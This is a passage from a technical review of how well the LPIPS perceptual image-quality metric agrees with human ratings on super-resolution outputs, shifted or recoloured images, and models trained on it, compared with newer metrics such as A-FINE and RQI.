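| Super-resolution, older methods | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.478 |
| Super-resolution, regression networks | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.546 |
| Super-resolution, GANs | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.284 |

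LPIPS with VGG agreed with raters fairly well on the outputs of regression networks (0.733) but much less well on those of GANs (0.482). PSNR's agreement with raters fell by about as much, so it remained lower than that of LPIPS.

These correlations are for individual images. LPIPS did much better at ranking whole methods by their averages. Among the 12 super-resolution methods from 2013 to 2019 that Gu and colleagues list, the four with the highest human scores also have the four lowest average LPIPS distances. The SRCC with the human scores, calculated from the published averages, is 0.82 for LPIPS and −0.58 for PSNR. The best method, a GAN called ESRGAN, has a human score 180 points above the worst method's, which by the Elo formula gives it a 74% chance of winning a comparison between the two. Average LPIPS distances therefore matched people's preference for the new GANs over their blurrier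 predecessors, but LPIPS was much less reliable on single GAN images.

Gu and colleagues suspected that small misalignments partly explained the lower agreement on GAN outputs, because GANs often put edges and texture slightly out of place. They replaced the downsampling steps in AlexNet with versions that tolerate small shifts. This raised the SRCC from 0.486 to 0.514 on GAN outputs and from 0.560 to 0.592 on the whole dataset. The gap between the two did not close, so small shifts probably explain little of it.

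### Regression, GAN and diffusion models side by side

Chen and colleagues, who built DiffIQA, also made a test called SRIQA-Bench. They damaged and shrank 100 photographs, then had ten models enlarge them again. Two were regression models and eight were generative, including five diffusion models. With the original, each photograph has 11 versions, which form 55 possible pairs.

At least ten people judged each pair, with the reference between the two images. They had to choose the image that was clearly more faithful to the reference or, if the two were about equally faithful, the one with better quality.

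The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each metric agreed with the raters. The last row is the retrained LPIPS from the DiffIQA comparison.

| Metric | Regression models | Generative models | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 80.7 | 41.7 | 34.7 |
| LPIPS | 82.0 | 63.9 | 65.8 |
| LPIPS, retrained | 84.7 | 63.8 | 72.2 |

On the generative models, LPIPS agreed with raters in 63.9% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and PSNR scored only 41.7%.

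The drop from 82.0% for regression models to 63.9% probably overstates how much harder generative images are for LPIPS. The percentages in the regression column all fit a total of 300 pairs, or three per photograph, the number you get by pairing two outputs and the original with each other. Two of those three pairs include the original, which LPIPS always ranks first. People usually prefer the original to a blurry enlargement too, so LPIPS easily agrees with them on these pairs.

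The averages also give rough agreement rates for pairs that combine an output from a regression model with one from a generative model. If every column includes the original, there are 1,600 such mixed pairs among the 5,500. To produce the overall averages, PSNR must have agreed with raters on only about 10% of them, LPIPS on about 67% and retrained LPIPS on about 89%. These rates imply that raters overwhelmingly chose the generative image, even though they were told to put fidelity first, and that retraining made LPIPS favour generative images over blurry ones. Retraining did not improve LPIPS's agreement with raters on pairs of generative images, which stayed at 64%.

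Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered*, used LPIPS to rank the model families on the same set of outputs. LPIPS ranked GAN outputs above those of regression models, as people do. But it also ranked GAN outputs above diffusion outputs that look better. In their examples, the diffusion models produced clearer building contours, more accurate faces and more realistic animal fur, yet had worse LPIPS scores.

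LPIPS now lags behind newer generative models, much as PSNR did when GANs arrived. Yu and colleagues think that LPIPS mainly responds to the presence of fine detail, whether or not that detail makes sense, but they don't test this interpretation. Their study also isn't independent evidence of a drop in agreement, because its images come from SRIQA-Bench and the visual judgements in the examples are their own.

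### The same models on different photographs

In *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*, Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025) used the same seven models (two GANs, two transformers and three diffusion models) on several collections of photographs. Each model enlarged 312 test photographs by a factor of four, which gave 2,496 images including the originals.

At least 15 raters compared each pair of images of the same scene and picked the one that looked better. Su and colleagues calculated the SRCC between each metric and the human scores separately for each photograph, then averaged the results. This avoids the pooling problem in the hallucination study by Ryou and colleagues.

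The last two columns show how often the model that scored best on a metric was also the raters' top choice. Guessing at random among seven models would match the raters' choice 14% of the time.

| Photographs | LPIPS, SRCC | PSNR, SRCC | LPIPS finds the favourite | PSNR finds the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIV2K | 0.415 | −0.079 | 41% | 19% |
| Set5 and Set14 | 0.282 | −0.204 | 24% | 6% |
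| RealSR | 0.008 | −0.116 | 11% | 5% |
| DRealSR | −0.141 | −0.355 | 4% | 1% |

LPIPS was a mediocre predictor of human preferences on DIV2K, had no predictive value on RealSR, and was slightly misleading on DRealSR. Using it to choose the best model for a DRealSR photograph would have been worse than choosing at random. PSNR did worse than LPIPS on every dataset, with a negative SRCC on each.

Su and colleagues ran the same calculation on three existing datasets, two of them made before diffusion models entered the field:

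| Dataset | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| BSD-SR (nine older methods) | 0.901 | 0.945 |
| QADS (21 older methods) | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| SRIQA-Bench | 0.466 | −0.346 |

LPIPS agreed closely with people on the older datasets, but so did PSNR, which beat it on BSD-SR. This suggests that deep features were hardly necessary for ranking blurry enlargements. On images from newer models, LPIPS agrees with people about half as well as before. It has a large lead over PSNR there, but mostly because PSNR's agreement fell much further.

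### Rating each image alone

The largest of these studies of diffusion models is *DISRQAD* (Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026). They chose about 10,000 detailed, clean photographs from 468,000 candidates and shrank them by a factor of two or four, sometimes after adding blur, noise or compression. Ten diffusion models and four other models then enlarged them. From more than a million results, Kukuzei and colleagues selected 10,000 diffusion outputs and 4,000 others, aiming for variety.

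More than 80 people rated the images, and each image received at least 13 ratings. Raters saw one image at a time, without the original or the small input, and chose one of five categories from "very poor" to "excellent". Kukuzei and colleagues point out that an attractive image rated this way can score well even if it misrepresents the scene.

| Metric | SRCC, non-diffusion outputs | SRCC, diffusion outputs |
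|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, VGG | 0.763 | 0.300 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 0.723 | 0.282 |
| PSNR | 0.630 | 0.257 |
| SSIM | 0.597 | 0.271 |
| Median of 51 metrics | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The VGG version of LPIPS fell from 0.763 to 0.300, and its lead over PSNR shrank from 0.13 to 0.04. Retraining on SRIQA-Bench raised the AlexNet version only from 0.282 to 0.294 on diffusion outputs and made the VGG version slightly worse.

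The two columns don't separate images with invented detail from images without it, because the non-diffusion group includes Real-ESRGAN, a GAN that Chen and colleagues count among the generative models. So LPIPS can still do well on a group that mixes blurry outputs with some GAN outputs, which fits the finding in PIPAL that LPIPS distinguishes those two kinds quite well.

### A disagreement without invented detail

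The GigaBench study of billion-pixel images (Fusconi, Costanzino and colleagues, 2026) also asked people to rank enlargements, but it doesn't test generative models. *Benchmarking Learnable Representations for Gigapixel Image Compression and Super-Resolution* compares ordinary interpolation with methods that fit a mathematical description to a single image. Implicit methods store the image in a neural network, explicit methods store it as soft coloured blobs, and hybrid methods combine a grid of values with a small network. None of them is trained on other photographs, so none can fill in plausible leaves or hair.

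In the human study, 170 people saw crops from nine images and ranked four enlargements of each by perceived quality. One enlargement came from each family and one from interpolation. At fourfold enlargement, interpolation received 50% of first places and the hybrid method 39%. At eightfold, people rated the two about equally.

Fusconi and colleagues conclude that LPIPS keeps PSNR's order of the families (hybrid, interpolation, explicit, implicit) and does not reproduce the human one (interpolation, hybrid, implicit, explicit). That conclusion holds for the best LPIPS score in each family, but the explicit method with the best LPIPS score was not the one that people saw. For the four methods in the human study, the average LPIPS distances at fourfold enlargement, over the same nine images, are:

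| Method | Average LPIPS | Rank by LPIPS | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.287 | 1 | 2 |
| Interpolation | 0.341 | 2 | 1 |
| Implicit | 0.460 | 3 | 3 |
| Explicit | 0.493 | 4 | 4 |

LPIPS ranked the four methods as people did, except for the top two, which were also close in the human ranking. That is a better result for LPIPS than the paper suggests, although four methods and nine images are too few to prove much.

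### Why agreement falls

At least four things could explain why LPIPS agrees less with people on generative images. Raters may not have seen the reference, the reference may be poor, the images may differ too little in quality, or detail invented by the model may itself distort LPIPS scores. The studies only partly separate these explanations.

A hidden reference can't be the main reason for the low agreement. Agreement was low on PIPAL, where raters judged similarity to the original, and on SRIQA-Bench, where they could see the original and had to put fidelity first. In the study by Kukuzei and colleagues, raters never saw a reference, yet LPIPS reached 0.763 on the non-diffusion outputs. The question raters were asked also seems to matter less than one might expect. Su and colleagues calculated an SRCC for LPIPS of 0.466 on SRIQA-Bench, where fidelity came first, and 0.415 on DIV2K, where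 people simply picked the better-looking image. The two sets share five models.

The ideal test would collect ratings of the same generative outputs with and without the reference, and compare LPIPS with both. Kukuzei and colleagues came close in a pilot with 50 outputs, where they collected both kinds of rating and choices between pairs. But they used the pilot only to pick a rating procedure, and chose ratings without a reference because these agreed more closely with the choices between pairs.

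Poor references probably explain some of the drop, since LPIPS can't score an image as better than the original, as the DiffIQA results show. Su and colleagues provide the best evidence that this matters in super-resolution. They used the same seven models and procedure throughout, so the difference between 0.415 on DIV2K and −0.141 on DRealSR must come from the photographs or something associated with them.

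The cause is less clear. Su and colleagues attribute the result on RealSR to poor originals and the one on DRealSR to large image sizes, but later in the paper they describe the originals in DRealSR as limited in quality too. They had people rate the originals as well as the outputs, so they could check whether LPIPS does worse on the photographs whose originals people liked least, but their main analysis doesn't include that comparison.

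Poor references don't explain the DISRQAD results as easily. Kukuzei and colleagues filtered their originals for quality, and no-reference metrics, which don't use the original, also did much worse on diffusion outputs. The no-reference metric that did best on non-diffusion outputs scored 0.813 on those and 0.415 on diffusion outputs. PIPAL also used high-quality originals, and agreement still dropped on GAN outputs.

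The fall in no-reference metrics fits the idea that diffusion outputs are simply closer to one another in quality, which makes them harder to rank. How much closer would they have to be? Suppose that LPIPS measures quality with a random error whose typical size $e$ is the same for all images, and that $s$ is the spread of true quality in a group. Pearson's correlation between the two is then

$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

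In DISRQAD, Pearson's correlation for LPIPS with VGG was 0.719 on non-diffusion outputs, which implies an error about 0.97 times the spread in image quality. With the same error, the correlation would drop to the 0.329 observed on diffusion outputs only if their quality varied about a third as much. That is possible, since modern diffusion models rarely produce images as bad as the worst output of an older model, but it would be a very narrow range for images that Kukuzei and colleagues selected for variety.

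Other evidence suggests that small differences between images don't fully explain LPIPS's weak agreement with raters. Random error pushes a correlation towards zero, not below it, so it can't explain the negative values on DRealSR. In SRIQA-Bench, pairs of one blurry and one sharp image should be easy to rank, but LPIPS agreed with raters on only about two thirds of them. The metric that Chen and colleagues proposed agreed with 78.9% of people's choices between generative outputs, compared with 63.9% for LPIPS, so the differences weren't too small for any metric to predict those choices.

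The remaining factor is invented detail, which none of the studies of generative models isolates, though all include it. It often comes with other differences, such as greater sharpness than the reference or a narrower range of quality. The texture experiments in the previous section come closest to isolating it, because the fresh sample of grass that LPIPS underrated was as sharp and as real as its reference. For the same reason, LPIPS should underrate a well-restored lawn even if the reference is perfect and the raters can see it.

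## Small shifts, colour changes and images optimised for a low LPIPS score

LPIPS scores can differ from human judgements even when the reference is good and the picture contains little texture. Most people can't tell a photograph from a copy shifted sideways by one pixel, but the LPIPS distance between them is above zero.

### Why a one-pixel shift changes the features

Small shifts affect LPIPS partly for the same reason textures do. When an image shifts, the network's responses shift with it, but LPIPS still compares each position with the same position in the reference.

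The rest comes from the way the network shrinks its grids between layers. VGG uses max pooling, which divides a channel into blocks of 2 × 2 positions and keeps only the largest response in each block. A small shift can move a response from one block into the next. Suppose a row of responses is 6, 2, 2, 6, 6, 2, 2, 6. Pooling in blocks of two gives 6, 6, 6, 6. After a shift of one position, the row becomes 2, 2, 6, 6, 2, 2, 6, 6, and pooling gives 2, 6, 2, 6. The pattern in the image is the same, but half of the pooled values have changed. AlexNet's first layer adds to the problem by applying its filters only at every fourth pixel.

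The standard remedy is to blur the responses before discarding any positions. In the example, taking the larger of each response and the next one gives 6, 2, 6, 6, 6, 2, 6, 6. Averaging each value with its two neighbours, with double weight on the middle one, gives 5, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 5, 6. Keeping every second value yields 5, 5, 5, 5 for the original and 4, 6, 4, 6 for the shifted copy. The shift therefore changes each value by 1, whereas without the blur it changes half of them by 4.

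Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, built this blur into LPIPS and tested it. To find out which shifts people notice, they first showed thirty people pairs of 256 × 256 crops, with one shifted by 0 to 9 pixels relative to the other, and asked whether the two were the same. The participants knew that some pairs might be shifted, which probably made them more watchful than usual.

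Ghildyal and Liu then shifted both distorted versions of every patch in the BAPPS test data and counted how often this changed which version a metric scored as closer to the original. The last three columns give the results.

| Shift | People who saw no difference | LPIPS | SSIM | LPIPS with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 80.7% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 pixels | 56.0% | 3.4% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
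| 3 pixels | 34.7% | 3.8% | 13.7% | 1.5% |

LPIPS rarely flips at this size, and is much steadier than SSIM when the shift is two or three pixels. When Ghildyal and Liu shrank the patches to 64 × 64, where one pixel is a larger share of the picture, a one-pixel shift flipped LPIPS 6.8% of the time and SSIM 13.1%.

The blur barely reduced agreement with raters. The AlexNet version with blur scored 70.5% on BAPPS, compared with 70.7% for a version retrained in the same way without it. A low flip rate alone is not evidence of accuracy, since a metric that always chose the left patch would never flip. The blur also doesn't solve the larger problem with generated images, because Gu and colleagues got only a small gain on GAN outputs from a similar change to the pooling.

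Shifts matter more when a study compares distances across different photographs. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) shifted the reference patches in BAPPS instead of the distorted ones. With a three-pixel shift, standard LPIPS lost only 0.27 points on the forced-choice test, while MS-SSIM lost 11.1. On the same-or-different test, LPIPS lost about 3 points with a shift of only two pixels. This is probably because a forced choice compares two distances from the same reference, so the shift adds a similar amount to both. The same-or-different test ranks pairs from many photographs together, and a shift adds far more distance to a picture full of sharp edges than to a smooth sky.

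### Rotation and scaling

Ding and colleagues tested larger movements when they introduced DISTS. They took LIVE, a database of distorted photographs, and shifted each reference image sideways by 5%, rotated it by 3 degrees, enlarged it by 5%, or did all three. SSIM's rank correlation (SRCC) with human scores fell from 0.948 on the original database to about 0.17 after each change. The correlation for LPIPS fell from 0.932 to 0.811 after the shift, 0.908 after the rotation and 0.893 after the enlargement. When altered and unaltered pairs were ranked together, LPIPS scored 0.779 and DISTS 0.928.

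Ding and colleagues collected no new ratings for this test and assumed that the changes were too small to affect the human scores. People would probably notice a 5% shift, because in Ghildyal and Liu's test they spotted a 3.5% shift (9 pixels in 256) nine times out of ten. The assumption is therefore that a visible shift doesn't make an image look worse, which is plausible for perceived quality but less so for fidelity.

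Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, measured directly how large a change must be before people see it. To compare metrics, they converted each one's distances to a common scale using the human scores in TID2013. They then ran 1,500 forced-choice trials to find the point on that scale where people could just pick out the distorted image. Finally, they worked out how far a picture had to move for each metric to reach that point. The table gives these thresholds for ImageNet photographs. Shifts are in degrees of visual angle, where one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

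| Change | People | LPIPS | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.23° | 0.05° | 0.036° |
| Rotation | 3.6° | 0.15° | 0.19° |
| Enlargement | 3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

By this measure, LPIPS is sensitive to rotations more than twenty times smaller than the smallest one people notice, which makes it about as sensitive as plain pixel error. The exact figures are uncertain because the LPIPS rotation threshold has a margin of error of 0.11 degrees and the conversion relies on TID2013, where the VGG version of LPIPS agrees only moderately with people. The result also depends on the images used. On small images of handwritten digits, the LPIPS rotation threshold was 3.7 degrees, close to the human one. None of the six metrics matched people on every kind of change.

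A threshold marks the point at which people start to see a change, but it doesn't measure how large a visible change looks. To study this, Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues (2024), in *RAID-Database*, collected more than 20,000 judgements from 105 people on 864 images altered by rotation, shifting, scaling or noise. For each judgement, a person saw four images, shown as two pairs, and said which pair differed more. A statistical method uses these answers to estimate how quickly the perceived difference grows as the alteration gets stronger.

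*Response to Affine Transforms of Image Distance Metrics and Humans* (Daudén-Oliver, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues, 2025) compared six metrics with these data. LPIPS distances grew almost linearly with rotation, shift and scaling, as the human responses did. But the metrics did not reproduce which photographs people found most changed. For LPIPS, the SRCC across photographs was 0.80 for noise, 0.70 for scaling, 0.30 for shifts and −0.90 for rotation. With only five photographs, none of the correlations was statistically significant, and even −0.90 could be chance. The study found no significant agreement between LPIPS and people on which photographs geometric changes altered most, but it is too small to establish that they disagree.

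### Noise in brightness and noise in colour

An image file usually stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), but software can describe the same pixel in other ways. YUV uses one number for brightness and two for colour. Lab does the same, with a scale meant to make equal numerical steps look like roughly equal changes to people.

In *CHROMA*, Sotelo, Gardella and Musé (2026) used these descriptions to test whether LPIPS gives equally strong noise the same score. They added very faint noise in RGB, YUV, Lab and HSV (hue, saturation and value) to photographs from a set of 1,000, using either the same noise in all three channels or separate noise in each. They adjusted the strength so that the noise had the same power after conversion back to RGB. With noise on every pixel, PSNR would be about 46 dB in each case.

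LPIPS gave clearly different distances, the largest for noise added in YUV. Whether the channels shared their noise also made a large difference in YUV but almost none in Lab.

LPIPS may be right to give unequal scores to noise of equal power. People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, so a good metric should treat the two differently. JPEG files usually store colour at lower resolution for the same reason. Sotelo and colleagues used no raters, and they describe the noise as invisible. Their result therefore shows that LPIPS distinguishes between changes people can't see, but not that it misjudges visible colour noise.

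They also found that the relationships between colour channels differ between real photographs and images from generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, most clearly in RGB and Lab. They suggest that training with losses like LPIPS leaves these relationships partly uncontrolled. If so, an image could have a low LPIPS distance and still show signs that it was generated, but they didn't train any generators to test this.

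### Visible colour changes

Eimon and Kalva (2026), in *PSIM*, give two examples where LPIPS and human judgements differ. In the first, one copy of a photograph has chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a poor lens leaves around edges, and the other has a reduced number of colours. People found the copy with fewer colours closer to the original. In the second, one copy has obviously altered colour saturation and the other has noise that is hard to see. PSNR, SSIM, DISTS and CIELAB, a standard formula for colour difference, also did poorly on these cases.

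Eimon and Kalva chose the examples to show what their rival metric, PSIM, does better than LPIPS. Their larger tests are more informative and less one-sided. The table gives the SRCC with human scores on pairs of smartphone photographs that differ in colour and on the colour distortions in TID2013.

| Metric | Smartphone photographs | Colour distortions in TID2013 |
|---|---|---|
| CIELAB | 0.665 | 0.749 |
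| LPIPS | 0.396 | 0.804 |
| DISTS | 0.549 | 0.805 |
| PSIM | 0.636 | 0.886 |

LPIPS did well on the TID2013 images, better than CIELAB. The distortions in that set include colour fringes and reduced colours, which also create new edges and patterns that the network's filters can pick up. On the smartphone photographs, which differ in colour from one manufacturer to another, LPIPS did much worse than a formula that uses no neural network. LPIPS probably misses a slightly warmer tint because its network was trained to name objects, and the tint doesn't change what an object is, though Eimon and Kalva don't test this explanation.

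For generated images, this means that a restored portrait with the wrong skin tone could get a better LPIPS score than it deserves.

### Different images with nearly the same features

Researchers also use LPIPS as a training loss. After each training image, they compute the LPIPS distance between the model's output and the original, then adjust the model to reduce that distance. This is a harder test of the metric than scoring finished images, because training can lead the model to produce any kind of image that the metric fails to penalise.

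Such images exist because the network discards information. In the pooling example, the pairs (6, 2), (2, 6) and (6, 6) all become 6. The network also sets negative responses to zero. LPIPS then drops the overall strength of the responses at each position and gives many channels little or no weight. Two images can therefore look different but have nearly the same weighted features.

Ding and colleagues showed the effect by using metrics to recover a photograph. Starting from random noise, they repeatedly adjusted the pixels to reduce the distance from the photograph. With LPIPS, most of the structure and detail returned, but visible artefacts remained even though the distance had fallen far below its starting value. DISTS recovered the photograph. It counts the image's own pixels as an extra layer, so no two different images can have identical features.

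Minimising LPIPS left artefacts in the recovered image. This may be because the image has almost the same LPIPS score as the photograph, or because the search stopped at a point where every small adjustment increased the LPIPS distance.

### Training on a metric and then scoring with it

In practice, training with LPIPS can work well. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, trained 44 networks, using each of 11 metrics as the loss for four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, super-resolution and compression. Then 25 people compared pairs of results on 20 photographs, with the original shown between them, and chose the one of better quality.

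People preferred the networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS on three of the four tasks. For noise removal, they preferred the networks trained on MS-SSIM or on mean absolute error, the average size of the pixel differences. The networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS kept fine detail in that task but sometimes left noise in smooth areas, as if it were texture. Several metrics that predict human scores well on older databases were worse training losses than mean absolute error.

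In the same study, Ding and colleagues ranked the 11 networks for each task by each metric. The network trained on a metric came first by that metric in 43 of 44 cases and second in the other, which they used as a check that training had worked. But some of the networks that ranked first by the metric they were trained on produced images with obvious flaws, such as ripples beside edges, white dots and exaggerated contrast.

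LPIPS is therefore not an independent check on a model trained on it. A low score shows that the training succeeded and carried over to new photographs, but it is not a fair reason to rank the model above one trained on a different loss, because only the first model was trained to lower that score. Switching to another metric built on the same VGG features restores only part of the independence, since Ding and colleagues warn that metrics of similar design can also miss the flaws.

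LPIPS ranked the 11 networks much as people did, with an SRCC between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the task, compared with 0.16 to 0.53 for mean absolute error. This is good evidence for using LPIPS to judge networks trained on other losses. The correlations are probably slightly inflated, though, because LPIPS ranks the network trained on it first, and on three tasks people also ranked that network near the top.

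*Texture Interpolation as Texton Matching* shows an extreme case, a degenerate image that is almost exactly halfway between two textures as measured by LPIPS. This target is easier to exploit than a low distance, because an image can be equally far from two textures without resembling either. Over 100 pairs of textures, images optimised for this target averaged 0.938 on an automatic realism score, between two ordinary blending methods at 0.920 and 0.952.

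### One loss among several

Developers seldom train on LPIPS alone. A pixel loss constrains brightness and position where the LPIPS features barely change. An adversarial loss trains a second network to tell outputs from real photographs, and penalises the model when that network succeeds. Together, these losses rule out many of the odd images that would have a low feature loss. Ballé and colleagues mixed LPIPS with mean squared error for a similar reason. Even in the comparison of 11 losses, every network was first trained on mean absolute error, so the LPIPS stage began from reasonable images rather than noise.

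DeblurGAN-v2, a model for removing blur, shows the usual recipe. Its loss is

$$0.5\,\ell_{\text{MSE}}+0.006\,\ell_{\text{VGG}}+0.01\,\ell_{\text{Adv}}$$

where the terms are the squared pixel error, the squared difference between features from one VGG layer, and the adversarial loss. The middle term is a simpler relative of LPIPS. The weights say little about how much each term matters, because the terms are on different scales.

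The reply addresses the concern about artefacts but not the one about independence. If LPIPS is one of the loss terms, training still lowers the LPIPS score, and a reader can't tell how much of a good score comes from that. Ding and colleagues have the same problem when they retrain DeblurGAN-v2 with DISTS in place of the pixel and VGG terms. The average DISTS distance on a test set fell from 0.22 to 0.18, as expected from training on DISTS. Their evidence that the pictures also look better is two examples with sharper edges and stronger contrast.

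## Do other metrics do better, and when are human raters needed?

LPIPS may do badly on generated images because of its own design, or because no current metric handles them well. Retraining helps to tell these explanations apart because it changes the weights but keeps the formula. If LPIPS only needed better weights, training it on human judgements of generated images should fix the problem.

### What retraining can and can't fix

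Kukuzei and colleagues retrained LPIPS on SRIQA-Bench, where half of the models are diffusion models, and tested it on the ratings in DISRQAD. On non-diffusion outputs, its rank correlation (SRCC) with the ratings rose from 0.723 to 0.752 with AlexNet and from 0.763 to 0.778 with VGG. On diffusion outputs, the correlation barely changed with AlexNet and fell from 0.300 to 0.267 with VGG.

SRIQA-Bench is small for retraining metrics, with 1,100 images of 100 scenes, and nearly all the metrics got the same training recipe whether or not it suited them. A larger dataset might help more. But retraining also made the metrics much worse on three collections of images that didn't come from super-resolution.

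The formula probably limits what LPIPS can learn, as the DiffIQA results suggested. Chen and colleagues retrained LPIPS and other metrics on the same data. Agreement with raters on DiffIQA rose by only 5.6 percentage points for LPIPS and 8.1 for DISTS, but by 22.6 for AHIQ and 27.9 for TOPIQ, two metrics that end in a trained network. LPIPS and DISTS always give the reference the best score, which AHIQ and TOPIQ don't have to do.

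Retraining worked better in *CLPIPS*, where people judged similarity. Twenty participants each tried to recreate ten target images with a text-to-image model, rewriting the prompt ten times per target. They then ranked the ten results by similarity to the target. Training changed only the LPIPS weights, using pairs of results and the loss

$$\max\{0,\; d(\text{target},\text{closer})-d(\text{target},\text{farther})+0.03\}$$

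where "closer" is the image that the participant ranked higher. If LPIPS gives the two images distances of 0.40 and 0.42 in the right order, the loss is 0.01. In the wrong order it is 0.05. The loss reaches zero once the closer image leads by 0.03.

The paper leaves tests on unseen images to future work, so some of the resulting rise in SRCC with the human rankings (from 0.432 to 0.524) may come from images used in training. The participants ranked images by their similarity to a target, so the gain is in measuring fidelity, not realism.

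### Metrics that let the test image win

A-FINE, the metric that Chen and colleagues proposed, adds a score for the test image alone to a comparison with the reference:

$$D(x,y)=F(x,y)+\lambda(x,y)\,N(y),\qquad \lambda(x,y)=e^{\,k\,(N(x)-N(y))}$$

Here $x$ is the reference, $y$ is the test image, and a lower $D$ is better. $F$ is a fidelity term built like DISTS. $N$ is a naturalness score that a small network computes from a single image, and it is lower for more natural images. The constant $k$ is learned and is never negative.

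Take $k=1$ and a grainy reference with $N=0.5$. Compared with itself, the reference has $F=0$ and $\lambda=1$, so $D=0.5$. Suppose a restored copy has $F=0.3$ and $N=-0.5$. Its weight $\lambda$ is $e^{1}=2.72$, which gives $D=0.3-1.36=-1.06$, a better score than the reference gets. A blurred copy with the same $F$ and $N=1.5$ has $\lambda=0.37$ and $D=0.85$, so it comes last. LPIPS could never rank the restored copy above the reference. (The full metric also rescales both terms, which this example leaves out.)

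The weight shrinks when the reference looks more natural than the test image, and A-FINE then works much like an ordinary full-reference metric. On DiffIQA, it agreed with raters in 78.5% of the pairs where the test image was better, compared with 23.7% for LPIPS. It was less accurate than LPIPS where the reference was better (82.3% against 94.7%). Chen and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and warn that a very poor reference can still bias the fidelity term.

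A-FINE keeps most of its advantage over LPIPS without its new training data. Trained only on three older collections, it agreed with raters on 78.7% of SRIQA-Bench pairs, compared with 82.4% for the full version and 65.8% for LPIPS. With VGG as its network, it reached 79.8%.

The Relative Quality Index (RQI) of Su and colleagues is a training method that can be applied to many metrics. A full-reference metric normally learns from an original photograph paired with a damaged copy, and the label is the copy's opinion score. RQI lets any damaged copy serve as the reference and trains the metric to predict the difference between the two scores. If two copies scored 4 and 2, the label is +2 in one order and −2 in the other. The trained metric can therefore rate a test image as better than its reference.

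The method also produces far more training pairs. PIPAL has 116 altered versions of each photograph, so RQI gets 116 × 115 = 13,340 ordered pairs per photograph instead of 116. In many of these pairs, the two images differ only slightly in quality.

Su and colleagues trained a network called MANIQA on PIPAL both ways. RQI raised its SRCC with human preferences from 0.624 to 0.744 on the DIV2K photographs and from 0.372 to 0.529 on DRealSR. PIPAL dates from 2020 and its generative images come from GANs, so the network improved on newer models without training on their outputs.

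However, Su and colleagues chose this network and training set as the best of nine combinations using the same human scores they report, so the figures are somewhat inflated. LPIPS also remains better at assessing ordinary distortions. On KADID-10k, a collection of distorted photographs, LPIPS scored 0.809 and the RQI metric scored 0.669.

### Why the ranking of metrics changes

The table compares these metrics with DISTS, TOPIQ and Q-Align. TOPIQ is a learned metric with full-reference and no-reference versions, and the table shows the full-reference one. Q-Align is a no-reference metric that computes a score from the probabilities a large vision-language model assigns to five quality levels. The SRIQA-Bench column gives the percentage of pairs on which a metric agreed with raters, and the other columns give the SRCC. A dash means none of these three studies reports a comparable figure.

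| Metric | SRIQA-Bench | DIV2K | DRealSR | DISRQAD, diffusion outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 65.8% | 0.415 | −0.141 | 0.300 |
| DISTS | 72.4% | 0.610 | −0.102 | 0.232 |
| A-FINE | 82.4% | 0.581 | 0.484 | 0.310 |
| TOPIQ | 67.0% | – | – | 0.397 |
| RQI | – | 0.744 | 0.529 | – |
| Q-Align | – | – | – | 0.415 |

How a metric compares with LPIPS depends on the benchmark. A-FINE leads LPIPS by more than 16 points on SRIQA-Bench but only barely on DISRQAD. DISTS beats LPIPS on SRIQA-Bench but does worse than it on DISRQAD. FSIM, a hand-designed metric from 2011, varies the most. It agreed with raters on only 41.0% of the pairs in SRIQA-Bench, worse than guessing, but scored 0.386 on DISRQAD's diffusion outputs, ahead of LPIPS, DISTS and A-FINE.

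The mix of images partly explains this. SRIQA-Bench contains many pairs of one blurry and one sharp image, and a metric that scores the blurry one higher ranks nearly all of them wrongly. DISRQAD's diffusion group contains no outputs of regression models, so that weakness has little effect on FSIM's results there. On pairs of generative images in SRIQA-Bench, FSIM rose to 49.5%, and DISTS led LPIPS by only 2.7 points.

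Another cause is that SRIQA-Bench compares versions of one photograph, while DISRQAD pools outputs from thousands of photographs. Su and colleagues calculated the SRCC on SRIQA-Bench both ways, and the order of two metrics flipped even though the images and ratings were the same. Within each photograph, A-FINE beat DeQA-Score, a no-reference metric similar to Q-Align, by 0.778 to 0.681. With all photographs pooled, DeQA-Score led by 0.598 to 0.574.

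The raters' task may matter as well. SRIQA-Bench raters compared two versions of one photograph, one of which could be the original, while DISRQAD raters saw one image at a time, as a no-reference metric does. DISRQAD's originals are also clean, so A-FINE has less chance to benefit from its main advantage, coping with flawed references. A-FINE's naturalness term alone had an SRCC of 0.623 on non-diffusion outputs and −0.001 on diffusion outputs.

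DISRQAD may also favour Q-Align and TOPIQ, the two metrics at the top of its column. Kukuzei and colleagues chose which outputs to have rated by clustering them on several measurements, including these two scores. This probably spread the chosen images widely over both scores, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation.

Despite these differences, most metrics share LPIPS's weakness on diffusion outputs. Of 62 metrics and retrained variants, 60 agreed less with raters on diffusion outputs than on the others. The best of the 51 standard ones, a relative of Q-Align, reached an SRCC of only 0.431. If scores and ratings follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, LPIPS's SRCC of 0.300 means that it puts two random diffusion outputs in the same order as the ratings about 60% of the time, compared with about 64% for Q-Align.

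Results also vary between diffusion models, so a metric that works well for one may be nearly useless for another. Q-Align's SRCC, for example, was 0.714 on PassionSR's outputs and 0.178 on DiT4SR's.

### Images of similar quality

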